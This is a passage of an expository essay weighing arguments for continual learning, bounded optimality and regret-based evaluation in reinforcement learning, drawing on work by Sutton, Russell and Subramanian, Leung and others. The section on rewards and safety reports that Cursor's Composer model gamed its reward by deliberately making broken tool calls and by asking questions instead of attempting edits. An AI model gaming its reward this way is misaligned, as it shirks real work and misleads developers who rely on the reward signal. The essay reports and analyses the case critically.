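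In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed state the hypothesis more boldly than the 2024 paper, which says it holds "in many decision-making problems". Javed says that the world is infinitely big and contains infinitely many things to learn. Sutton says that nothing an agent does in such a world could be called optimal. Both accept that developers should train models before release, but they object to freezing the weights afterwards, which they regard as the main fault of large language models. Sutton estimates that language is 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. He attributes the success of AI in mathematics and board games to their rules being known in advance.

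They also reject the idea of solving the problem with synthetic data, which developers generate by program to supplement human writing. Sutton argues that a small program can only produce a small world. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and get good results. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and correct them repeatedly, and that an agent should do this itself by learning a model from experience. This is a fair point about cost, and it matters for tasks that no human expert understands well enough to simulate, such as flying a drone by echolocation. But it doesn't show that simulation fails where a company is willing to pay for the engineers.

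In continual learning, a neural network that updates all its weights on one new example can lose much of what it had already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. Continual backprop keeps adding units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that the initial random weights supply. Both ideas fit the research programme in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), in which an agent that can slow its learning about stable parts of the environment can also speed it up when those parts start to change. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract for a NeurIPS talk on the design behind the lab's name, describes an agent in which every component learns continually, including the abstractions it uses for planning.

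Javed concedes that the 20-watt goal is impossible with current technology, since just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more power than that. Sutton estimates that computers become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would be on course to reach the goal in a decade. In July 2026, BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* described Oak Lab as still in its earliest stages. The lab is a bet on the hypothesis, and its existence isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true.

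### Learning after deployment

The practical case doesn't depend on Oak Lab, because companies already run systems that learn from their users. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticise what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which developers train an agent, freeze its policy and release it. Developers used this approach for the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, and for the reinforcement-learning systems that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors.

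In a "measurable deployment", an agent lacks the capacity or resources to be optimal but still receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. For example, a ride-hailing platform can count completed rides, and a coding assistant can record which suggestions its users accept. Behdin and colleagues argue that every such deployment is a continual reinforcement-learning problem, in which the best agents never stop learning. They accept that a program like the one that solved checkers has nothing left to learn.

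They identify four sources of change after deployment:

- **The agent's own actions.** A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of video may change what its users like.
- **The environment's dynamics.** Hardware ages, seasons pass and markets shift for reasons unrelated to the agent.
- **The goals.** A company may revise the reward when regulations or its own priorities change.
- **Novelty.** The agent meets sequences of events that its training did not include, among them rare disasters.

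These are common in practice, but they don't all require learning. If demand for taxis depends on the day of the week, a fixed policy that takes the day as an input can handle it. Behdin and colleagues describe the effect of the agent's actions by noting that each history produces a new function for all future interactions, and that no history recurs. This is also true of an MDP, where the history grows at every step but a fixed policy can be optimal.

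The central step in the argument, that the best agent must keep searching if no policy within its reach is optimal, also needs another premise. Suppose a robot earns a reward for guessing which of two lights will come on each minute, and the lights follow a fixed list of a trillion entries with no pattern. A robot with a kilobyte of memory gets a reliable reward signal every minute, but it cannot store the list, so it cannot represent the optimal policy. Because earlier entries don't help it guess the next one, constant adjustment is no better than always guessing the same light. Continued learning helps only when recent experience is a guide to the near future, as it was in the house with ten rooms. This is often true of real deployments, but it doesn't follow from the size of the world.

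Behdin and colleagues test the idea on a simulated pendulum that gradually rusts. The agent applies one of seven levels of torque to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there, while friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of time. One agent learned for 250,000 steps in a single run. The experimenters copied its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum. On the rusting one, the learner stayed close to optimal, but the copies fell behind because they had not learned the larger torques that the stiffer hinge required. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

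The result is convincing for an agent that can neither sense the rust nor remember how the rod responded to earlier torques. But the pendulum is a small world, and it is hard to control because the friction drifts. A policy trained across the whole range of friction, with enough memory to estimate the current level from the rod's motion, might cope with the rust without changing its weights. The experiment doesn't include such an agent, so it doesn't show whether continued learning would outperform a better fixed policy.

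Policies trained in simulation often fail on real robots because simulators get friction, mass and sensor delays slightly wrong. Behdin and colleagues treat this mismatch between simulation and reality as evidence for continual learning, and mention a grasping method that needed 5,000 real samples where earlier work had used 580,000. A robot that adapts after 5,000 attempts has a reason to learn after it leaves the simulator, but it could then stop learning until its joints begin to wear.

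### Cursor Tab and Lyft

The most impressive numbers come from commercial systems. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which Cursor published in September 2025, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. They give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

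$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below a quarter.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more probable when they lead to high reward and less probable when they lead to low reward. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right],$$

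where the average is over suggestions that the current policy makes. Once the weights change, the old data no longer come from the current policy, so the company has to release the new version to users to collect more. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that covers between 25 and 33 million requests.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Behdin and colleagues present these figures as an example of the benefit of agents that never stop learning. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, and the improvement consisted almost entirely of showing fewer unwanted ones. That is useful to programmers, and it is what the new reward encourages. But Cursor had trained the previous model by other means, and a model trained the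 new way for a month and then frozen might have scored just as well. To measure the effect of continued learning, Cursor would have to freeze a copy of the new model and compare it with the updated version over the following weeks.

Frequent updates also serve the training method, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. A policy gradient needs fresh data even if programmers' habits never change.

Lyft's case is closer to what the hypothesis describes. Every few seconds, the company matches waiting riders to available drivers. Sending the nearest driver to each rider can work badly, partly because each trip determines where that driver will be free next. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that estimates how much a driver can expect to earn from a given place and time onwards, given local supply and demand. The matching takes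 these estimates into account, so if an airport is short of drivers, for example, a trip that ends there becomes more attractive. Lyft's algorithm updates the estimates in real time, whereas earlier systems of this kind learned them from historical data and then used them unchanged for an extended period.

Lyft tested the new algorithm for weeks in most of its markets with switchback experiments, in which a market alternates between the old and new algorithms. Dividing riders into two groups would have been less reliable because both groups would have competed for the same drivers. Lyft estimated that the change brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and let drivers serve millions more riders.

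This is much better evidence than a comparison of two product releases, but the $30 million is the value of the whole change. The new algorithm accounts for drivers' future earnings and learns continually. A fixed table of values from past data would have provided some of the benefit of accounting for future earnings, and possibly most of the revenue. An experiment that included such a table as a third option would show how much the live updates added. They probably added something, because Lyft began the project during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand collapsed and then recovered unevenly from place to place. Data from 2019 would have been a poor guide to 2021. It is less clear how much the updates were worth in an ordinary year.

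Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users over the same period, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These modest gains show that training on user feedback helped during the test, but not that it will always be needed.

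Javed counts both Cursor models as continual learning but considers the method inefficient. The company pools many users' reactions into one update, so a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with all the others. An agent that learns from a single stream of experience also can't pool reactions this way. A programmer who triggered a thousand requests a day would need about 68 years to generate the 25 million that Tab handles in an hour and a half.

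### Retraining and generalisation

Most companies already retrain their models from time to time, and Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate way to learn. They object to people deciding when to retrain. Performance declines until somebody notices, and in a field that humans understand poorly, nobody may know when to intervene or what to change. They would prefer an agent that makes these decisions itself.

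Once they grant that retraining counts, much of the disagreement is about how often to do it. Suppose performance falls by $d$ points a day after each retraining, and retraining costs as much as losing one point for $C$ days. Retraining every $T$ days then costs $C/T + dT/2$ a day on average, which is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{2C/d}.$$

With $C = 20$ and $d = 0.1$, the best interval is 20 days. If retraining becomes a hundred times cheaper, the interval shrinks to two days. As the cost approaches zero, the best schedule approaches constant updating, but a company with expensive retraining and slow drift may be right to wait. The formula also leaves out noise. Cursor needs billions of tokens of user interaction for each Composer update because smaller batches give too noisy a signal.

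A defender of fixed policies can also argue that broad training makes further learning unnecessary. Behdin and colleagues reply that such training gives an agent a good start but covers only the conditions that came up before release. Here they underestimate what a model with fixed weights can do with its context. The text of the current session is part of the agent state, and it changes with every message. Javed grants that new context changes a model's state and its next prediction. Behdin and colleagues allow that learning from context might count as continual learning, but they leave open whether a finite context is enough for exploration and for working out which past actions led to a reward.

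To explain why the weights should change as well, Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years some learn to walk by watching their feet. The example suggests that some changes require an agent to rebuild skills that everything else depends on. It isn't clear how many of the tasks people give language models require this. Many are more like starting work in an unfamiliar office, where reading the files and asking a few questions may be enough.

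### Rewards and safety

Behdin and colleagues concede that their argument fails where no trustworthy reward is available. A robot vacuum cleaner can get detailed feedback in an instrumented factory but only sporadic feedback in a home, where a failing sensor could also lead it to learn the wrong behavior. They therefore limit their thesis to deployments with a reliable reward signal, and observe that many companies with such signals still freeze their agents' policies.

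Reliability is hard to judge in advance, however, as Cursor found when training Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with than a simulator does, and that each trick works like a bug report. They also say that the risk is greater in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in the system that collects and processes the feedback.

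This matters for the safety objection to continued learning. Developers can test a fixed policy at length before release, and people then use that same policy. If the weights keep changing, test results go out of date. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that can change itself in real time is difficult to trust. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because the world changes around it and last year's tests may have little bearing on this year's conditions. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch to if the learner misbehaves. They also suggest that continual learning could help systems adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch.

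They are right that a frozen policy can become dangerous, but the usual alternative to continual learning is a frozen policy that people replace after testing a new one. Cursor does this quickly with Composer. It runs every new version through a set of tests and releases it only if it finds no significant regressions, so the weights stay fixed between releases. The tests catch only the faults they measure, and five hours is a short time to look for others. Still, Cursor has only one version to examine. If every user had a separate copy that learned only from them, as Javed would like, a company with a million users would have a million models to test, and each would keep changing after the test.

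## The case for defining optimality relative to the agent's own machine

A finite machine that can't follow an optimal policy still has a best program among those it can run. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed that AI researchers aim for this program, and they called an agent that runs it bounded optimal. Their proposal keeps an optimum as the goal, as convergence theory does, but defines it relative to the machine, so the machine can always achieve it. The best program might settle on a fixed policy or keep learning for as long as it runs.

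### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian begin with perfect rationality, the standard of classical decision theory. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Computing which action to take requires time, so no machine can meet this standard outside trivial environments.

AI researchers had mostly worked with a weaker standard, calculative rationality. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, even though it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time before choosing a move.

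One remedy is to have the agent choose its computations as well as its actions. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined a kind of rationality, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality, that maximises expected utility after accounting for the resources used in deliberation. For each move, a metalevel-rational chess program would examine whichever positions led it to the best choice in the time available. But working out which positions those are is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. Simple rules that limit how far ahead a program looks help in practice, but nobody had shown that they were the best rules.

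The way out is to stop optimising single decisions. Programs generate both actions and computations, and designers have control over programs. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, a machine $M$ runs a program for one time step, updates its internal state and produces an action. If the program is still computing, the action may be to do nothing, and the environment carries on in the meantime. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the finite set of programs that $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$, weighted by how probable each environment is. The bounded-optimal program is then

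$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over every function from observations to actions, including those that no program could compute in time. Bounded optimality limits computation time, whereas the earlier definition of a bounded agent limits the number of internal states but allows any amount of computation per update.

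A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of chess grandmasters under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify which.

### The mail sorter

One problem that can be solved is that of a machine that reads the ZIP code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine earns 1 for a correct bin, 0 for a wrong one, and something in between for the reject bin. The next letter arrives at an uncertain time, and the machine must then act at once to avoid a jam.

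The machine has a set of recognition routines, each with a running time and a quality, which is its probability of being right. A program is a sequence of these routines, which the machine runs in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer of the best routine that has finished.

Running a sequence of routines can be useful only when the deadline is uncertain. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the best routine that finishes in time. If there is instead no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, the machine should run the single routine with the highest quality minus $c$ times its running time.

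Russell and Subramanian's example has three routines, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. The most accurate routine finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.21. The middle one is worth 0.25 and the fastest 0.16. Running the fastest and then the middle one gives

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.25,$$

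because the quick answer is the best available between 2 and 7 seconds, and the better one after that. This is no improvement on the middle routine alone. Having a quick answer ready is worth 0.1, but starting the middle routine two seconds later costs 0.1. If the fastest routine took one second, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and would be the best program.

When there are many routines, a method based on dynamic programming finds the best sequence without trying every one. Russell and Subramanian tested it in a simulation with 40 neural networks whose accuracy rose with running time according to an assumed formula. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence earned about 7% more on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

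The word "provably" in their title refers to a proof that the sequence is the best program for a machine that can only run routines from a given list, one after another. A real chip can do much more. For instance, a programmer might let a slow network reuse the partial results of a fast one, and the proof doesn't rule out that this would sort more letters.

### Allowing for a faster machine

The strict definition is also fragile. In the example, saving one second on one routine changed which programs were best, and a proof about one processor may not apply to the next model. Theorists who study algorithms handle the same difficulty by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar because they think strict bounded optimality may be too strong to allow many interesting general results.

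Let $kM$ be a version of the machine that is $k$ times faster, or has $k$ times the memory, and let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ obtains in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal, in the worst-case sense, if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

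So one fixed increase in speed must let the program match any rival on the original machine, once environments are complex enough. When all that matters is how quickly a program finds a correct answer, this is the usual definition of an optimal algorithm.

The looser standard lets a designer build one program for unknown deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. Suppose a program specialised for one deadline produces its answer at time $t$. The series includes a program designed for a deadline between $t$ and $2t$, which finishes in less than $4t$, counting the earlier runs. A machine four times as fast therefore has an answer at least as good by time $t$, whatever $t$ is.

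With the three mail-sorting routines, this program is worth about 0.55 on the faster machine, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original one. Most of that gain comes from the hardware. The best program for the faster machine is worth about 0.58, so not knowing the deadline lowers the value by only about 0.03 in this example.

Bounded optimality is attractive because it applies to the machine one actually has, and the asymptotic version gives up some of that. An owner whose robot has an ordinary processor can't use a guarantee about one that is four times as fast. The asymptotic definition also ignores everything below $n_0$ and allows any speedup factor $k$, though Russell and Subramanian would not be satisfied with an enormous $k$. It identifies programs that are "basically along the right lines".

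### When the environment runs the program

Both versions leave the machine outside the environment, so nothing in $\mathbf{E}$ can slow the processor or change the program. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in stages. They first let the program rewrite itself, so that at each step it outputs an action and the program to run next, within fixed limits on time and memory. They then move the code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program is, so the model includes the owner who swaps the robot's memory card. A separate computer still runs the code at this stage, but in the final version the environment runs it too.

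There is then no need for separate actions and observations. The agent is whatever bits $\pi_t$ occupy a certain part of the world at time $t$, and the world's dynamics $\rho$ give the probability of each $\pi_t$ from what came before. The best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right],$$

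where $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, $\gamma_t$ is a discount weight and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits.

The maximum is over $\pi_1$ alone, and everything later is an average over what the world might do with those first bits. The formula therefore maximises the expected utility of starting the world off with a particular short string in a particular place, and Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the string make a genuine choice. The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. It does need to limit the initial program to $\tilde l$ bits, since otherwise the best one might be infinitely long. The agent may grow beyond that limit after the first step.

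Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. The agent starts as a square block of cells. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that a certain pattern in the block, its "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside the block can destroy the heart, so the best initial block is the one expected to protect it longest. This block need not contain any description of the goal.

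This describes a household robot more faithfully than Russell and Subramanian's account does, because battery drain and the risk to the robot's memory affect its value like everything else. But it is harder to use. Orseau and Ring accept that it may be a step backward for narrow applications, since it hides the loop of actions and observations that a designer would want to reason about. They also admit that we know far too little about $\rho$, which represents the universe the agent lives in.

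### What a small memory does to the best learner

If the best program for a small machine were just a rougher version of the ideal agent, convergence theory would still be a good guide to building it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2024) uses an economic model to examine whether this is so. One of $N$ possibilities is true, and which one never changes. In each period, a learner with $M$ memory states guesses which possibility is true, receives a noisy clue and moves to another memory state. It never finds out whether a guess was right, and it aims to maximize its long-run average utility. Leung calls the world small if $N/M$ is small, and big otherwise.

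Suppose a robot has to learn which of four equally likely cupboards holds the cups. Each day it gets a clue that points to the right cupboard with probability 2/5 and to each of the others with probability 1/5. A Bayesian robot with unlimited memory would eventually be certain. A robot with four memory states could use one for each cupboard and believe the latest clue. It would be right 40% of the time.

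It could also ignore two of the cupboards and use two memory states, "probably" and "surely", for each of the others. When a clue supports its current view, it moves to "surely". When a clue points to the other cupboard it considers, it moves one step in that direction with a small probability. If the cups are in one of these two cupboards, it is right nearly 8/9 of the time. Ignoring the other two cupboards raises its overall accuracy to about 44%.

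Leung shows that this pattern is more general. When clues are weak enough, a learner that ignores half of a set of equally likely possibilities does better than the best one that considers them all. It can also pay to ignore a possibility because it is improbable or unimportant, or because it is hard to distinguish from another. In small worlds these shortcuts disappear. The best learner's loss relative to a Bayesian one is less than

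$$K r^{\lfloor (M-1)/N \rfloor}$$

for some constants $K$ and $r < 1$ that depend on the problem, so it shrinks exponentially as the memory available per possibility grows. With enough memory, no nearly optimal learner ignores anything.

A world with only four cupboards is "big" in this sense if the robot has only four memory states. The robot can represent the best policy, since always choosing the right cupboard takes a single memory state, but it lacks the memory to find out which cupboard is the right one.

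Extra memory can change which answer is best. Suppose three possibilities have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the last two are easy to tell apart. A learner with one memory state should always guess the first, which makes it right 40% of the time. If a learner with two states can distinguish the last two with 90% accuracy, it should ignore the first and guess between them, which makes it right 54% of the time. These two learners will never give the same answer, even if they start with the same beliefs and always receive the same clues.

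Game theory has a similar result, which Russell and Subramanian cite as a precedent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Neyman proved that players with few enough internal states have an essentially cooperative equilibrium in the same repeated game.

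These results support Russell and Subramanian's suspicion, which they admitted they couldn't prove, that a program designed for calculative rationality may be a poor starting point for finding the best program on a limited machine. But the results come from very simple settings. In Leung's model, the truth is fixed and the learner's guesses have no effect on anything.

### Who finds the best program

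A finite machine always has a best program, but Leung points out that a model allowing arbitrary probabilities may have none. If the robot ignores two cupboards and always moves when a clue contradicts it, it is right 40% of the time. If it moves with probability 0.1 instead, it is right 43.8% of the time, and smaller probabilities bring it closer to 44.4%. But at zero the robot never switches cupboards and is right only 25% of the time, so no probability is best. A real machine has a smallest positive probability that it can generate, so it does have a best program. Its lifetime is also limited, so it would do better with a larger probability that lets it learn sooner.

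Finding the best program is much harder than showing that there is one. Choosing the best controller of a given size is NP-hard even when the designer has a complete model of the environment. Russell and Subramanian expect learning to do much of the searching for good programs, and they prove a result for the mail sorter. If a learning algorithm finds, for each running time, a routine within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one, and estimates its quality to within $\epsilon_q$, then the sequence built from these routines is within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ of the best program. For example, if $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\epsilon_q = 0.01$, the sequence loses at most 0.04. However, this learning happens outside the agent, before it starts work, and the resources it uses aren't counted. Russell and Subramanian leave open what happens when the agent itself has to learn.

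Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, does count the cost. Sunehag's work-bounded agent is a fixed system with a changing store of programs, learned parameters and data. It has a limited budget of computational work, which it also has to use for reading its observations, updating its beliefs and deciding what to compute. For a store $r$ and a task described by $x$, the least work needed to reach performance level $q$ is

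$$w_r(\lambda) = \min\{\text{Work}(r; x, p) : |p| \le \lambda \text{ and the result reaches level } q\},$$

where $p$ is extra input, such as a hint, of length at most $\lambda$. Limiting the hints matters because a long enough hint could contain the answer. Getting hold of a useful store is a separate task with its own cost, so Sunehag compares complete plans over a series of future tasks.

For example, suppose a robot needs 500 units of work to make a map of the house and 2 units per task to keep it up to date, and saves 12 units each time it uses the map. If every task needs the map, the savings equal the work of making and updating it after 50 tasks. If the robot needs it only for tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then over 1,000 tasks the map saves 120 units, while upkeep alone takes 2,000. The best plan would be not to make the map, even though it would save work each time it was used.

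Sunehag also describes a search for useful routines that is guaranteed to finish. It tries every routine up to a certain length on a finite set of training tasks, alternating the steps of each candidate with those of an exhaustive method that is known to work, so a candidate that never halts can't keep the search from finishing. The routine it selects needs no more total work on the training tasks than the exhaustive method. Counting the computation used by the search makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the best program much easier to find, because there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ routines of up to 100 bits. Sunehag also notes that saving work on the training tasks doesn't guarantee a saving on future ones.

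### Dependence on the assumed environments

The formula for $l_{\text{opt}}$ also contains $\mathbf{E}$, which the designer has to supply. If $\mathbf{E}$ is a single house, the best program may have the floor plan built in and be useless in the house next door. A Bayesian agent also starts from assumptions, but in Leung's model, one with unlimited memory learns the truth from any prior that gives the truth some weight. If the designer was wrong about which cupboards were likely, the bounded-optimal robot may have no memory state in which it would choose the right one, and then no number of clues will correct the mistake.

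More memory reduces this dependence. Leung describes a simple learner that stores only its current favourite hypothesis and its confidence in it. As memory grows, its performance approaches perfect learning for every prior and every set of payoffs, provided the designer knows how the clues relate to the truth. So the designer's assumptions matter most on small machines, where bounded optimality also differs most from the classical standard.

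Which of Orseau and Ring's embedded agents counts as optimal can depend entirely on the choice of environments, because an environment that contains the agent's code can respond to that code. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1, so no agent can be asymptotically as good as all the others in every environment. A sensible designer would give such a contrived environment little weight, but that judgement about the world can't come from the definition of optimality.

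### Use in design

Bounded optimality has had little success as a method for building agents. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) reports Zilberstein's 2008 judgement that it is difficult to achieve, has very few successful examples, and is less promising in practice than other ways of handling limited resources. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* uses the same term for the more modest aim of choosing the best of the inference strategies a system already has. This is much easier to achieve, and the mail sorter is closer to it than to a search through every program a chip could run.

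The underlying idea that thinking uses resources has been more influential. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource-rational analysis, in cognitive science, counts the effort of thinking in the agent's utility function and looks for the policy that is best overall. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that gather far more context than an easy task needs. It divides the effort an agent used by the minimum the task requires, so an agent that used five times the minimum scores five. This requires knowing the minimum, which is realistic for simple test tasks but not for open-ended ones.

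One practical lesson of bounded optimality is that engineers should compare whole programs on the hardware and under the deadlines that will apply in use. A program that makes better decisions but finishes too late then correctly ranks lower. The 7% gain in the mail sorter came from such a comparison. But an engineer can compare two programs this way without knowing anything about the optimal one.

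## The case for judging agents without an optimal policy

Bounded optimality still measures agents against an optimum, though a different one. A more radical proposal is to drop the optimum altogether. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the habit of treating learning as the search for a solution. For example, researchers train a program on backgammon or Go, expect it to reach optimal play after enough games, and then let it stop learning. Convergence theorems fit this habit because they guarantee that the search ends. Abel and colleagues would rather treat learning as adaptation and study agents that keep improving.

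Abel and colleagues took the word "dogma" from an essay by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and they admit that it sounds more negative than they intend. They are criticising an unstated habit that few people would defend as a doctrine. They quote the field's standard textbook, in which Sutton and Barto point out that an agent can try to maximise its reward without ever reaching the maximum. Defenders of convergence can accept this too, and keep the optimal policy as a standard to approximate. Anyone who gives up that standard needs another way to tell a good learner from a bad one, and Abel and colleagues leave open what that should be.

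*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) models adaptation on evolution. It draws on open-ended novelty search, which favours behaviour unlike anything tried before instead of optimising a reward. But novelty alone can't be the measure of an agent, since a household robot could keep behaving in new ways and still fail at its chores.

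### Four foundations

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) keep reward but change the standard the agent is judged against. They reject four foundations of the traditional theory and propose a replacement for each.

| Traditional foundation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The MDP as the model of the environment | The history process, which assumes very little about the environment |
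| Fixed products of learning, such as an optimal policy, as the goal | Behaviour in response to experience |
| The expected sum of rewards as the measure of success | Deviation regret |
| Benchmarks that restart the environment after each episode | Benchmarks with no resets and no clear Markov state |

Bowling and Elelimy object to MDPs mainly because of the assumptions that usually come with them, such as that the agent can get from any state to any other. Go satisfies this assumption because players can start again and repeat the same moves, but a robot that has broken a vase can't go back. In an earlier version of the paper (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025), they note that moving to POMDPs would not solve the problem, because the same assumptions usually come along.

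If an agent is judged by its behaviour rather than by a fixed product of its learning, training and testing are no longer separate phases, because all past experience is training for future experience, which is the test. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) describe a common practice that does not fit this view. Researchers choose an agent's settings for Atari games by trying each one for 200 million frames, then report results over 200 million frames. An agent with only one lifetime can't be tuned this way, since each trial would take that whole lifetime.

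The argument against fixed policies is weaker. Elelimy and colleagues reason that an agent too small to represent the optimal value function must rely on an approximation that changes over time. But the robot guessing from a patternless list of lights was too small in this way, and changing its guess didn't help. The argument is also partly circular, because they want foundations for problems in which learning never ends, and a final policy would end it. Their case holds for such problems, but it doesn't show how common they are.

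An experimenter can easily estimate the expected sum of rewards by restarting the environment many times. Without resets there is only one run, and its total reward may depend more on where the agent happened to end up than on how well it learns.

Episodic benchmarks still mostly lack a replacement. Elelimy and colleagues suggest putting agents with deliberately limited capacity into modest environments, to imitate a world much larger than the agent. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten desirable properties of a continual learner, such as retaining old skills while learning new ones within a fixed memory. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten over a single lifetime without resets.

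Elelimy and colleagues want to replace all four foundations because each one supports the others. An MDP guarantees that an optimal policy exists, and benchmarks with such a policy encourage people to look for it. Elelimy and colleagues work out only two of the replacements in detail, the history process and deviation regret.

### The history process

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a finite set of actions and $\mathcal{O}$ a finite set of observations. The possible histories are all finite sequences of action and observation pairs, and an environment $e$ gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history and action:

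$$\mathcal{H} = \bigcup_{n=0}^{\infty} (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{O})^n, \qquad e : \mathcal{H}\times\mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}),$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{O})$ is the set of probability distributions over observations. The next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. Since the history grows at every step, no history occurs twice in a run, and the agent can never return to an earlier situation.

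Hutter's AIXI works in much the same setting. Elelimy and colleagues take their version of the setting from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which models goals as preferences over histories. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, a reward function can represent them. The agent in a history process therefore still tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, but an observer judges its success differently.

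An MDP is a history process in which most of the past makes no difference. The new formalism differs only in not assuming this. As a result, almost any future could follow any past, so no theorem can guarantee the agent a particular reward. Elelimy and colleagues therefore make claims about the agent's performance in hindsight, as researchers do for adversarial bandits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. Even if the payouts follow no fixed rule, one can still prove that the agent did nearly as well as the best single arm.

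As in the earlier definition of a bounded agent, a policy $\pi$ chooses each action based on the current agent state, which is one of finitely many. Here, however, a separate learning rule $\sigma$ selects the policy after each history, so a neural network's learned weights are part of the policy, not the agent state.

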